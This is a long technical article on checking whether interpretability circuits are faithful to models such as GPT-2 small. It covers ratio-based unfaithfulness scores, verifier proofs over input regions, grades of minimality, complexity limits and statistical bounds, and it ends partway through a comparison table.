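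$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{model}}|}{|Q_{\text{model}}|}.$$

A perfect circuit has $U = 0$. But if the model hardly reacts to the change of prompt, the denominator is close to zero, and even a small error gives a very large score. In an invented example, the model's effect is 0.002 on one prompt and the circuit's is 0.042, so the gap is 0.04 and $U$ is $0.04/0.002 = 20$. On another prompt, the model's effect is 0.40 and the circuit's is 0.28, so the gap is 0.12 and $U$ is 0.3. Unfaithfulness is about 67 times as high on the first prompt, even though the circuit's error there is only a third as large.

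In the subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a real prompt with a score of about 20, while most prompts with the same template had low scores. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so the high score didn't come from averaging edge scores over different prompts. For this prompt, $U$ was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit but rose to around 80 for some larger circuits. They point out that a circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence while behaving quite differently elsewhere, so a good score on one prompt is weak evidence too. To reduce noise from such coincidences, they also scored each circuit by the highest $U$ at its own size or any larger size they tested.

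Prompts on which the model had a smaller effect tended to have higher unfaithfulness. The unfaithfulness score is divided by that effect, which would produce some of this pattern automatically. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts, so their high scores didn't come from unusually large errors.

The same problem can affect comparisons between versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one version and tested them on prompts from the others. It warns that on versions where the model is much less accurate, faithfulness may drop because the prompts are harder, not because the mechanism has changed.

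### Selective contribution scaling

A small effect raises $U$ only if the gap doesn't shrink in proportion. Wu and colleagues explain why it doesn't with a mechanism they call selective contribution scaling. For any set of edges that the information has to cross exactly once on its way to the output, the conductance scores add up to the model's effect, so each score can be read as that edge's contribution. When the model's effect is larger, the highest-scoring edges contribute much more, while the contributions of low-scoring edges change little.

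For example, suppose the circuit's edges contribute 0.45 on one prompt and the omitted edges contribute 0.05. If contributions add, $U$ is $0.05/0.50 = 0.1$. On a prompt where the model responds weakly, the circuit's edges might contribute only 0.01 and the omitted edges 0.04, so $U$ is $0.04/0.05 = 0.8$. The score is eight times worse on the second prompt, even though the gap between the circuit and the full model is slightly smaller.

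To test this, they ranked each prompt's edges by the size of their scores and averaged the ranks, weighting each by its edge's share of the total score. Scores of 8, 1 and 1 give $0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$, while scores of 4, 3 and 3 give 1.9. A higher value means the scores are more spread out. Prompts with small model effects tended to have more spread-out scores. On these prompts, a circuit of a given size captured a smaller share of the total score, and circuits that captured a smaller share had higher unfaithfulness.

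These patterns mostly held across the templates of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and at many circuit sizes. A direct comparison of two prompts from one template also supported the explanation. In the task with years, however, the absolute gap first rose with the model's effect and then fell. Wu and colleagues removed the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects before calculating this correlation, so it is weaker evidence for that task. All of this evidence is correlational because they didn't change the edges' contributions to see whether unfaithfulness would follow.

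The mechanism also can't produce a score of 20 by itself. If all contributions had the same sign, the omitted edges could not contribute more than the whole effect, so $U$ could not exceed 1. If contributions add, a score of 20 means the omitted edges' contribution is 20 times as large as the model's effect and opposite in sign to the circuit's. In the earlier example, the circuit would contribute 0.042 and the omitted edges −0.040, for a total of 0.002.

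An error of 0.04 may hardly matter to a researcher who only wants to predict the model's output. But the model has almost no preference on this prompt because two much larger influences nearly cancel, and a circuit that contains only one of them can't explain that.

For averages over many prompts, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did. This avoids the small denominators, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel, which is why it gives a perfect score in the first table. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of the model's absolute effects would avoid both problems. For the four prompts in that table, the error is then $14/16$, or 87.5%.

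### Failures without a small denominator

Small denominators plausibly explain the outliers that Miller and colleagues found. They less fully explain the wide spread of the middle half of the scores, because a few extreme values hardly affect that range. Prompts with moderately small logit differences could still account for some of that spread. Researchers would have to check the absolute gap on each prompt to find out how much.

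The argument about ratios doesn't apply to the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because the KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect. In the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the model's logit difference clearly favors one answer, the circuit's favors the other, and the two values are at least 10 apart. The senators circuit that Wu and colleagues tried on the teachers prompt also failed in absolute terms. But the senators and teachers prompts have different templates, so this failure doesn't show how often circuits fail on the kind of prompt researchers used to find them.

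On the matched John and Mary prompts, only one pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34, while the pair with Stephen and Jacob had 7.07. At that rate, a researcher who tests 100 random pairs has less than a 1% chance of seeing a failure this large, and one such failure would add only about 0.07 to the average.

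## What does it take to prove a circuit faithful over a whole region?

A longer search for bad inputs can find more failures, but it can't rule out failures on untested inputs. A proof can, because a verifier works with ranges of values instead of single values, which lets it bound how far the circuit's output can be from the model's anywhere in the region. If that bound is within the tolerance, the circuit is faithful on every input in the region.

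### From ranges to proofs

Take the toy network $f(x) = x + 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ again, with inputs from 0.93 to 1.03 and a tolerance of 0.2. Suppose the circuit keeps $h_1 = x$ and holds $h_2$ at 0.15. To bound the model's output, a verifier can push the range of inputs through one operation at a time:

$$x - 1 \in [-0.07,\ 0.03], \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) \in [0,\ 0.03], \quad h_2 \in [0,\ 0.3], \quad f(x) \in [0.93,\ 1.33].$$

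The circuit outputs $x + 0.15$, which lies between 1.08 and 1.18. The model's output minus the circuit's is therefore between $0.93 - 1.18 = -0.25$ and $1.33 - 1.08 = 0.25$. These bounds are correct, but they exceed the tolerance, so they don't prove that the circuit is faithful. The true gap is never larger than 0.15, and the bounds are looser because each is calculated from the model's output at one end of the region and the circuit's output at the other.

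Splitting the region reduces this mismatch. The same calculation puts the gap between −0.20 and −0.10 for inputs from 0.93 to 0.98, and between −0.20 and 0.20 for inputs from 0.98 to 1.03. Both ranges for the gap are just within the tolerance, which proves that the circuit is faithful over the whole region.

If the circuit holds $h_2$ at zero instead, splitting cannot produce a proof, because the actual gap at 1.03 is 0.3. A verifier that tries this input has a counterexample and can stop. If a verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit, the result is unknown.

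Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would give $2^{784}$ pieces, so verifiers for ReLU networks often split on neurons instead. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input through. Once the verifier assumes a mode for every neuron, the network is linear, and finding the largest gap is a standard optimisation problem. The digit network has 24 ReLU neurons, so the model and the circuit together could require up to $2^{48}$ cases. In a small region, though, many neurons can't change mode, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them.

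Tighter bounds also reduce the need to split. The verifier that Hadad and colleagues used, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron by linear functions of its input instead of fixed numbers. In the toy network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies between zero and the line $0.3(x - 0.93)$. The $x$ shared by the model and the circuit then cancels in the subtraction, and the bounds on the gap are −0.15 and 0.15 without any splitting.

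### Removing a component only with a proof

Hadad and colleagues put this check inside the greedy search, which removes a component only if the verifier returns a proof for the remaining circuit. The search starts from the full network, which matches itself on every input, and each removal leaves a proven circuit, so the final circuit is proven too. In the toy network with zero patching, the counterexample at 1.03 makes the search keep $h_2$, which the sampled test removed.

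If the verifier runs out of time, the search keeps the component. Timeouts can therefore make the circuit larger than necessary but can't make it unfaithful. Researchers can also stop the search early and still have a valid circuit. On the handwritten digits, circuits for small regions shrank steadily for about 300 seconds and reached their final size at around 500. For radii of 0.03 to 0.05, they shrank more slowly, and their sizes varied more between batches.

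The greedy search checks each component once. An exhaustive version repeats the pass until it can remove nothing more, because a component that was necessary at first may become removable later. A third version puts the components in a fixed order and uses binary search to look for a point where removing the first $m$ leaves a faithful circuit but removing the first $m+1$ doesn't. The procedure that gave lower bounds on circuit size takes the most computation. It tests the removal of every set of up to three components.

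| Procedure | Checks for $n$ components | For 34 neurons | For 72 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about $\log_2 n$ | 6 | 7 |
| Greedy search | $n$ | 34 | 72 |
| Exhaustive search | up to $n(n+1)/2$ | 595 | 2,628 |
| All sets of up to three | up to $n + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}$ | 6,579 | 62,268 |

Hadad and colleagues ran the last procedure only on the digits, with 14 checks in parallel and a limit of 30 seconds per check. At worst, the checks for one image would take just under four hours. In the main experiment, the greedy search averaged 18 seconds per check on the digits and 41 on the colour photographs.

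### Four grades of minimality

A proof of faithfulness doesn't show that the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a network of true/false values. Its output is the XOR of six components, which is true when an odd number of them are true. For inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

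where $\oplus$ means XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the network simply outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its own components equals $x_2$ on all four possible inputs.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Remaining waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | all six | $v_6$ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
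| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | $\{v_1\}$ is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ | none |

The paper gives $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of these five changes the output, so it is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example, because it stays faithful without $v_6$.

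Searches that remove one component at a time can return circuits much larger than necessary. If the greedy search starts with $v_6$ and works down to $v_1$, it removes $v_6$ and keeps the other five, because each member of a cancelling pair is needed while its partner remains. The exhaustive search returns the same five components, although $v_1$ alone would be enough. This circuit is faithful, but a researcher who concluded from it that the model needs all five components to compute $x_2$ would be wrong about four of them.

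### When adding a component breaks a circuit

In the same network, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't, and $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is faithful again. Adding $v_2$ breaks the circuit because it brings in one half of a cancellation without the other. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit also passes.

If the test is monotonic and every check gets an answer, the greedy search always returns a subset-minimal circuit. Let $C$ be the circuit it returns, and let $C'$ be any smaller circuit inside $C$. Pick a component that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. The search kept this component because the circuit failed the test without it. That failing circuit contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity $C'$ fails too.

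Hadad and colleagues then state a condition that is supposed to make a test monotonic. The test has to cover every pairing of an input from one region with patch values from a second region that contains the first. The activations that occur in the second region must also be "closed under concatenation", which means that if some components' values come from one input in that region and other components' values come from another, some input in the region must produce exactly that combination.

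A component added to the circuit no longer takes its value from the patch. If values combine freely, the smaller circuit has already passed a test with a patch that contains the component's new value, so the larger circuit adds no new cases to test.

Real networks rarely allow such free combination. In the toy network, $h_1$ is 0.98 only when the input is 0.98, and $h_2$ is 0.3 only when the input is 1.03, so no input gives both. The condition is even more restrictive in a strictly layered network, where some third image would have to produce all the first-layer values from one image and the value of any single second-layer neuron from another. Because the first layer determines the second, this is possible only if the neuron has the same value on the first two images. This must hold for every pair of images in the region, so every neuron after the first layer must be constant there. The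 output is then constant too, and even an empty circuit matches the model perfectly.

The minimality experiments used the digit network, which is strictly layered. Hadad and colleagues mention one empty circuit and exclude it from the results. If the condition had held in the other runs, the greedy search would have removed everything in those too, unless the verifier timed out. The theorem therefore doesn't show that their test was monotonic. The lower bounds on circuit size depend on monotonicity, so they aren't proven, and neither is the claim that some greedy circuits were as small as possible. No circuit in the experiments was smaller than its bound, which is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't prove it.

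### A gap in the proof

The proof of this theorem also has a step that is wrong as written. It assumes that patching the components outside a circuit leaves every component in the circuit at the value it has in an ordinary run on the same input. This is true only if no patched component feeds a component in the circuit. Suppose $a = x$ and $b = 2a$, and the circuit contains only $b$. If $x = 1$ and $a$ is patched to 3, $b$ becomes 6, but the proof gives it the value 2.

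In a strictly layered network, the condition on combinations repairs this step, because $b$ would have to be constant. The repair can fail if later components also read the input directly and the input isn't itself one of the components. Consider a network with

$$a = x_1, \qquad b = a + x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 1),$$

where $y$ is the output, and a region in which $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ both lie between 0 and 1. Every combination of $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 occurs in this region, so the condition holds. The model always outputs 0, and so does the empty circuit, whichever values from the region replace $a$ and $b$. Now add $b$ to the circuit, run it on $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, and patch $a$ with its value from $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. Then $b$ is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the output is 1. Adding a component has broken a faithful circuit even though the condition holds.

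The proof also has a smaller error that is easier to fix. At one point it compares the circuit's output on one input with the model's output on another, which would make even a perfect circuit look unfaithful whenever the output varies. Comparing the two on the same input throughout corrects this.

These objections come from checking the proof, not from a published critique. Hadad and colleagues posted the paper in February 2026, and there seems to be no correction or reply that addresses the objections. They affect only the claims about minimality, because the verifier checked the faithfulness of each circuit directly.

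A broader set of patch values would restore monotonicity. If each patched component can independently take any value in the range that interval propagation gives it, then a component added to the circuit always computes a value within its range, and the smaller circuit has already passed the test with that value patched in. But many of these combinations of values never occur in the model, and patching robustness was meant to exclude them. A circuit that has to withstand them would probably need more components.

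### How hard the problem is in principle

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Some cases can still be easy, such as when few neurons can switch between active and inactive within the region.

Finding a small faithful circuit is hard even when checking one is easy. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks made only of fully connected layers. For a single input, it takes one run to check whether a proposed circuit gives the model's output when everything else is removed. But deciding whether any such circuit of at most $u$ neurons exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

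If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than the single-input problem. It nests one search inside another, since each candidate circuit has to be checked for any input on which it disagrees with the model. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can efficiently translate the single-input problem into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist, but can't do this for the all-inputs version.

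The problem remains hard even when the network has few layers, and when several other properties of the network and circuit are small. Under standard complexity assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms that are guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any chosen percentage of its size.

A quasi-minimal circuit for one input is easy to find with the binary search described above. Whether this is also true for all inputs is an open question. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but, because it runs in polynomial time, is unlikely to find minimal ones in general. They think this explains why the circuits researchers find are often unfaithful or too large.

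The difficulty of the search explains why circuits are too large better than it explains why they are unfaithful. The toy network with two components has only four circuits, so the search is trivial, but the circuit $\{h_1\}$ still fails because nobody tested an input above 1. The hardness results also describe the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the problem easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far is against it.

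### Whether proofs can reach large models

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect this to change. They write that the best verifiers already handle networks with millions of parameters and routinely check moderately large image classifiers, but that transformers remain a major challenge.

For language models, the main obstacle is completing even one check, not the number of checks. The transformer proofs described earlier covered two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer, single layers of a model, and circuits in models that were very small or had been rebuilt for the purpose. If each check took 20 seconds, a greedy search over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take about a week, and a binary search would need only 15 checks.

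Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and it doesn't become linear after a finite number of case splits. Suppose a head attends to two positions that both carry the value 10, and each attention weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights add up to 1, so the output is exactly 10. A verifier that bounds the weights separately can conclude only that the output lies between 8 and 12. It then uses this wider range to bound later layers, where the range can widen further.

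The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI alignment research, doubts that better verifiers will solve the problem. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large neural networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC's example is *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a paper by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues that ARC supported.

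According to ARC, Gross and colleagues trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers (a task called max-of-k) and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use knowledge of the model's internal structure to avoid checking every input. Gross and colleagues thus use an understanding of the mechanism to shorten a proof, rather than using proofs to find a circuit as Hadad and colleagues do. Their guarantee also concerns accuracy over a finite set of inputs, not agreement across a continuous region.

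The shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. According to ARC, this is because a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose a circuit omits 1,000 components, each of which can move the output up or down by 0.01. If their effects are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.3. But a proof that can't rule out all of them pushing in the same direction has to allow for a total of 10.

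To get a better bound, researchers would have to prove that the effects don't line up, and ARC argues that proving such a lack of structure is often infeasible. Mathematicians have never proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. ARC therefore wants to replace proofs with "heuristic explanations". These assume there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and researchers revise them when they find more. For the max-of-k model, ARC's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

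ARC proposes to judge such explanations by how much surprise they leave, measured in bits. Its example is a network of logic gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each result counts as a coin toss that came up TRUE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. But one half of the network is the negation of the other, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total falls to 23. In this case, the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

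Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to become more powerful, while ARC thinks worst-case reasoning is the wrong standard for large networks. Proofs and heuristic arguments both have weaknesses. In the example with 1,000 small effects, a proof can give a bound far too loose to be useful even if the circuit is accurate on every input. In the example with the toy circuit $\{h_1\}$, a heuristic argument can fail. Someone who sees $h_2$ idle on every tested input and assumes it stays idle will be wrong for inputs above 1, unless they notice the threshold in its formula. A verifier finds the failure without anyone specifying where to look.

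## What can statistics guarantee when proof is out of reach?

Anyone who can run GPT-2 small can test the John and Mary circuit on random prompts, even without a verifier. Such tests can show, with a stated level of confidence, that the circuit rarely fails on prompts from the same source.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a researcher fixes a tolerance, draws $n$ clean prompts at random, each with its own random corrupted partner, and finds that the circuit passes every time. Let $p$ be the unknown share of such pairs on which the circuit fails. The chance that $n$ independent draws all avoid a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record:

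$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 prompts and no failures, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 prompts would produce no failures at most about one time in 20. In general, when no prompt fails, the 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so a 1% bound needs 460 prompts. A single failure among 300 raises the 95% bound to about 1.6%. These bounds don't depend on model size, so the same results from 300 tests give the same bound for a model with billions of parameters as for a toy network.

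The prompts have to be fresh, meaning that they weren't used to find the circuit. The sampling search of Hadad and colleagues guarantees that the circuit passes on the search's own three images, so passing on them gives no information about the failure rate. Three fresh images without a failure would only bound that rate at 63%. Choosing among circuits also weakens the bound. If a researcher tries 20 circuits on the same 300 prompts and reports one that never failed, dividing the 5% chance of error among the 20 raises the bound from 1% to 2%.

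The bound also holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from, and results can differ greatly under another. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) cut one layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256, swapped the values of randomly chosen units between two images in both networks, and counted how often the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

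A low failure rate doesn't rule out failure in the worst case. The circuit in the 784-input toy network would pass 300 random tests, and it does fail less than 1% of the time, but it still fails. About one matched pair in 10,000 exposed a severe failure of the John and Mary circuit, and ruling out a failure rate that low takes 30,000 tests without a failure. At three model runs per pair, that is 90,000 runs, far fewer than are needed to patch every edge on 1,000 prompts.

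### Putting limits on an average

Most published scores are averages instead of counts of passes and failures. If each prompt's score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the measured one, with 95% confidence. To pin an average down to within 0.05, a researcher needs 738 prompts. Small test sets leave a lot of room for chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates how far a faithfulness score can vary on a finite test set when neither the circuit nor the source of prompts changes. The median across the task versions it compared was 5.6 percentage points. In one case the estimate was about 122 points, because the score's denominator was nearly zero.

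Hoeffding's formula assumes that the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. People often check the results after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop once the score looks good, which makes a misleading result more likely. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every $n$ simultaneously. After 2,000 prompts, the simplest version allows an error of 0.070, compared with 0.030 for Hoeffding's formula.

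A second version of the interval, based on betting, is narrower when scores vary little. For each candidate value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the scores come in. If the candidate is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every candidate against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units.

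On the John and Mary task, this reduced the error after 2,000 prompts to about 0.005. Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads to their clean values in a corrupted run of GPT-2 small and measured the share of the logit difference recovered. The estimates ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, certifying an average share of at least 0.90 took 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simple version.

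These numbers are precise, but the score can overrate a circuit. It counts any recovery above 100% as 100% and any below zero as zero. In the earlier example, a circuit recovered 225%, −25%, 150% and 50% on four prompts. With these limits the average is 62.5%. The limits stop the errors from cancelling, but they also make the two overshoots count as perfect. Three heads that copy the right name were also enough for a score of 0.964, although they depend on earlier heads to work out which name that is. Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate for a given metric, not that the metric captures the mechanism. A narrower interval would not have corrected the wrong rankings that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found.

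Researchers who deliberately look for failures can still estimate the ordinary average if they reweight their results. A test drawn twice as often as it would be under the target distribution counts half as much. Asiaee always draws some tests from the target distribution, so no single result can get an enormous weight. This method is better for finding failures than for certifying a good circuit. For one of the reduced digit networks, it took 131 tests to certify 90% agreement, compared with 64 for ordinary random draws.

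### Certifying which components get selected

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use random sampling for a different kind of guarantee. They want the selected components to stay the same when somebody changes a few examples in the dataset. Their procedure works with any discovery method:

1. Take the dataset for one behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles or 100 prompts, and delete each example with probability $q$.
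2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
3. Do this 1,000 times and count each component's votes.
4. Keep a component if a statistical test shows that more than a share $t$ of runs would select it, and reject it if more than $t$ would leave it out. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

An edit means adding, removing or replacing one example. After $r$ edits, a run can give a different result only if at least one edited example survives the deletion. The chance that none survives is $q^r$, so a component's share of the votes can move by at most $1 - q^r$. A component whose share was above $t$ therefore keeps its majority as long as

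$$t - (1 - q^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r \le \frac{\ln(1.5 - t)}{\ln q}.$$

For images, Anani and colleagues use $q = 0.6$ and $t = 0.95$. One edit can lower a share by 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, and two edits can lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the guarantee covers a single edit. The new example can be anything, even a photograph of a different object. But making all 50 photographs slightly brighter counts as 50 edits, far more than the guarantee covers.

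The proof by Anani and colleagues establishes only that a certified component can't lose its majority after up to $r$ edits. They state a stronger theorem, that the decision on every certified component stays the same, which is false in general. Suppose the dataset for the toy network $f(x) = x + 10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ consists of 50 inputs between 0.90 and 0.98. Every run leaves out $h_2$, so the procedure certifies it as outside the circuit. Suppose one input is then replaced with 1.03, and the discovery method keeps $h_2$ whenever that input is present. The input remains in 40% of runs, so the share that leaves out $h_2$ falls from 100% to 60%, and the procedure abstains. Similarly, a component selected in every run can fall to being selected in 60% of runs after one edit and drop out of the circuit. This objection comes from checking the proof, not from a published critique.

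The example also shows that a stable circuit can be unfaithful. The input 1.03 exposes the circuit's failure, but the guarantee means that adding it to the dataset is not enough to bring $h_2$ back. The certificate covers only which components a method selects from a finite dataset. It does not bound the gap between circuit and model for any single input or patch value, and therefore does not bound it over a continuous range.

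Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, where the base method was EAP-IG. Each accuracy below is the best across all the circuit sizes they tried, and the size reported with it is the share of channels or edges kept in that circuit.

| Model and test data | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
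| ResNet-101, ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ResNet-101, photographs that fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-2 small, harder John and Mary prompts with added distractions | 79% | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

On three further image sets, certified circuits scored 92–98% and ordinary ones 72–93%. Circuits built by simple majority did worse than certified ones, so voting alone doesn't explain the gains. With a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. Because the scores for each image can be stored and reused, 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one.

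The high accuracies are evidence against faithfulness. On the photographs that fool classifiers, the circuits were right 94% of the time and the model 7%, so the circuits must have disagreed with the model on at least 87% of them. Anani and colleagues scored each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. For ordinary photographs, they also tested the circuits on the same images they had used to find them.

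The guarantees for GPT-2 small cover many more edits, from 8 to 59 in datasets of 100 prompts. The guarantees for 42 or more edits come from deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. Each sample then contains one prompt on average, and 37% of samples are empty. If an empty sample produced an empty circuit, no edge could get more than 63% of the votes. The lowest threshold used was 85%, so empty samples must have been handled in another way. If they were redrawn until they contained a prompt, the argument above would cover only 24 replacements at the 85% threshold, not 42.

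### Testing published circuits against ideals

A guarantee of stability says little about whether a circuit was any good to begin with. Two years earlier, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each get the higher score on about half the prompts. A circuit fails if the data show that its share lies outside the range from 40% to 60%.
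- **Independence.** With the circuit patched out, the score of what remains should carry no information about the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that does nothing. To find out how much a useless edge matters, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

The tests were applied to two models compiled with Tracr and to four circuits researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence the model has already seen.

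| Test | Two compiled models | Induction | Documentation | John and Mary | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the circuits that did better came from much smaller models. About half the edges in the greater-than circuit, which predicts years, could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about 20% of the edges in the indirect object identification circuit.

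A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, so even a bad circuit can pass when there are few prompts. The bound of $3/n$, by contrast, gets weaker as the number of prompts falls. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests for equivalence and independence miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the errors. The circuit with gaps of +5, −5, +2 and −2 on four prompts meets the ideal of beating the model on exactly half of them, while a circuit that is always 0.001 below the model fails if there are enough prompts.

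Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a lower standard. The John and Mary circuit and the circuit for years were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from its complement. But in GPT-2 small, removing the circuit did more damage than patching the entire model when the patch values were resampled, though not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

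In 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cited these results as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* uses hypothesis testing to deal with reused data. It swaps labels within pairs of examples, repeats the entire search for heads on the altered data, and checks whether the heads from the real data are unusually useful by comparison. Repeating the search each time accounts for the advantage that searching gives. A positive result doesn't show that the set of heads is minimal or unique.

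### Limiting what a search has missed

The diagnostic that Kramár and colleagues added to AtP\* in 2024 bounds the importance of the nodes that the ranking overlooked. In their examples, they set aside the 1,024 nodes with the highest AtP\* scores and patched random subsets of the rest, drawing a new prompt pair each time if the task had several. They used the same runs to estimate every remaining node's effect, by comparing the average effect of the subsets that contained the node with that of the subsets that didn't. If subsets with the node lower the metric by 0.50 on average and subsets without it lower it by 0.48, the node's own effect is about 0.02.

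A t-test then checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The limit is the smallest effect that the test can rule out for all the remaining nodes, so one uncertain node can raise it. In an example where AtP\* had missed an important node, the limit came close to that node's true effect fairly early. In another, where AtP\* had missed no node with a large effect, the limit kept falling as more subsets were patched.

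The test assumes that the effects of patched nodes roughly add up and that the results are close to normally distributed. In the network $\min(1, a+b)$, effects don't add up. If each node has a 10% chance of being in a subset, then 10% of the subsets that contain $a$ also contain $b$, and patching those subsets drops the output to 0. The diagnostic would estimate the effect of $a$ at about 0.1, although patching $a$ alone does nothing. This error is useful because it can point to a component that patching one node at a time misses.

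The limit applies to each node's average effect over the prompts. A node that matters only for one particular name can have a low average, and Kramár and colleagues saw a few such nodes. The diagnostic also doesn't limit the combined effect of all the nodes outside the circuit, which a faithfulness test measures. Asiaee later listed AtP\* among the methods for finding circuits to certify and suggested using its scores to steer tests towards likely failures, but both uses rely on the ranking and not on the diagnostic.

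### The guarantees side by side

The table includes the proofs by Hadad and colleagues and the statistical certificates of He and colleagues for comparison. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters.

| Guarantee | What varies | Kind | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the failure rate, or on a percentile of the error, from fresh random tests | Prompts and patch values from one source | Probabilistic | GPT-2 small (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso) |
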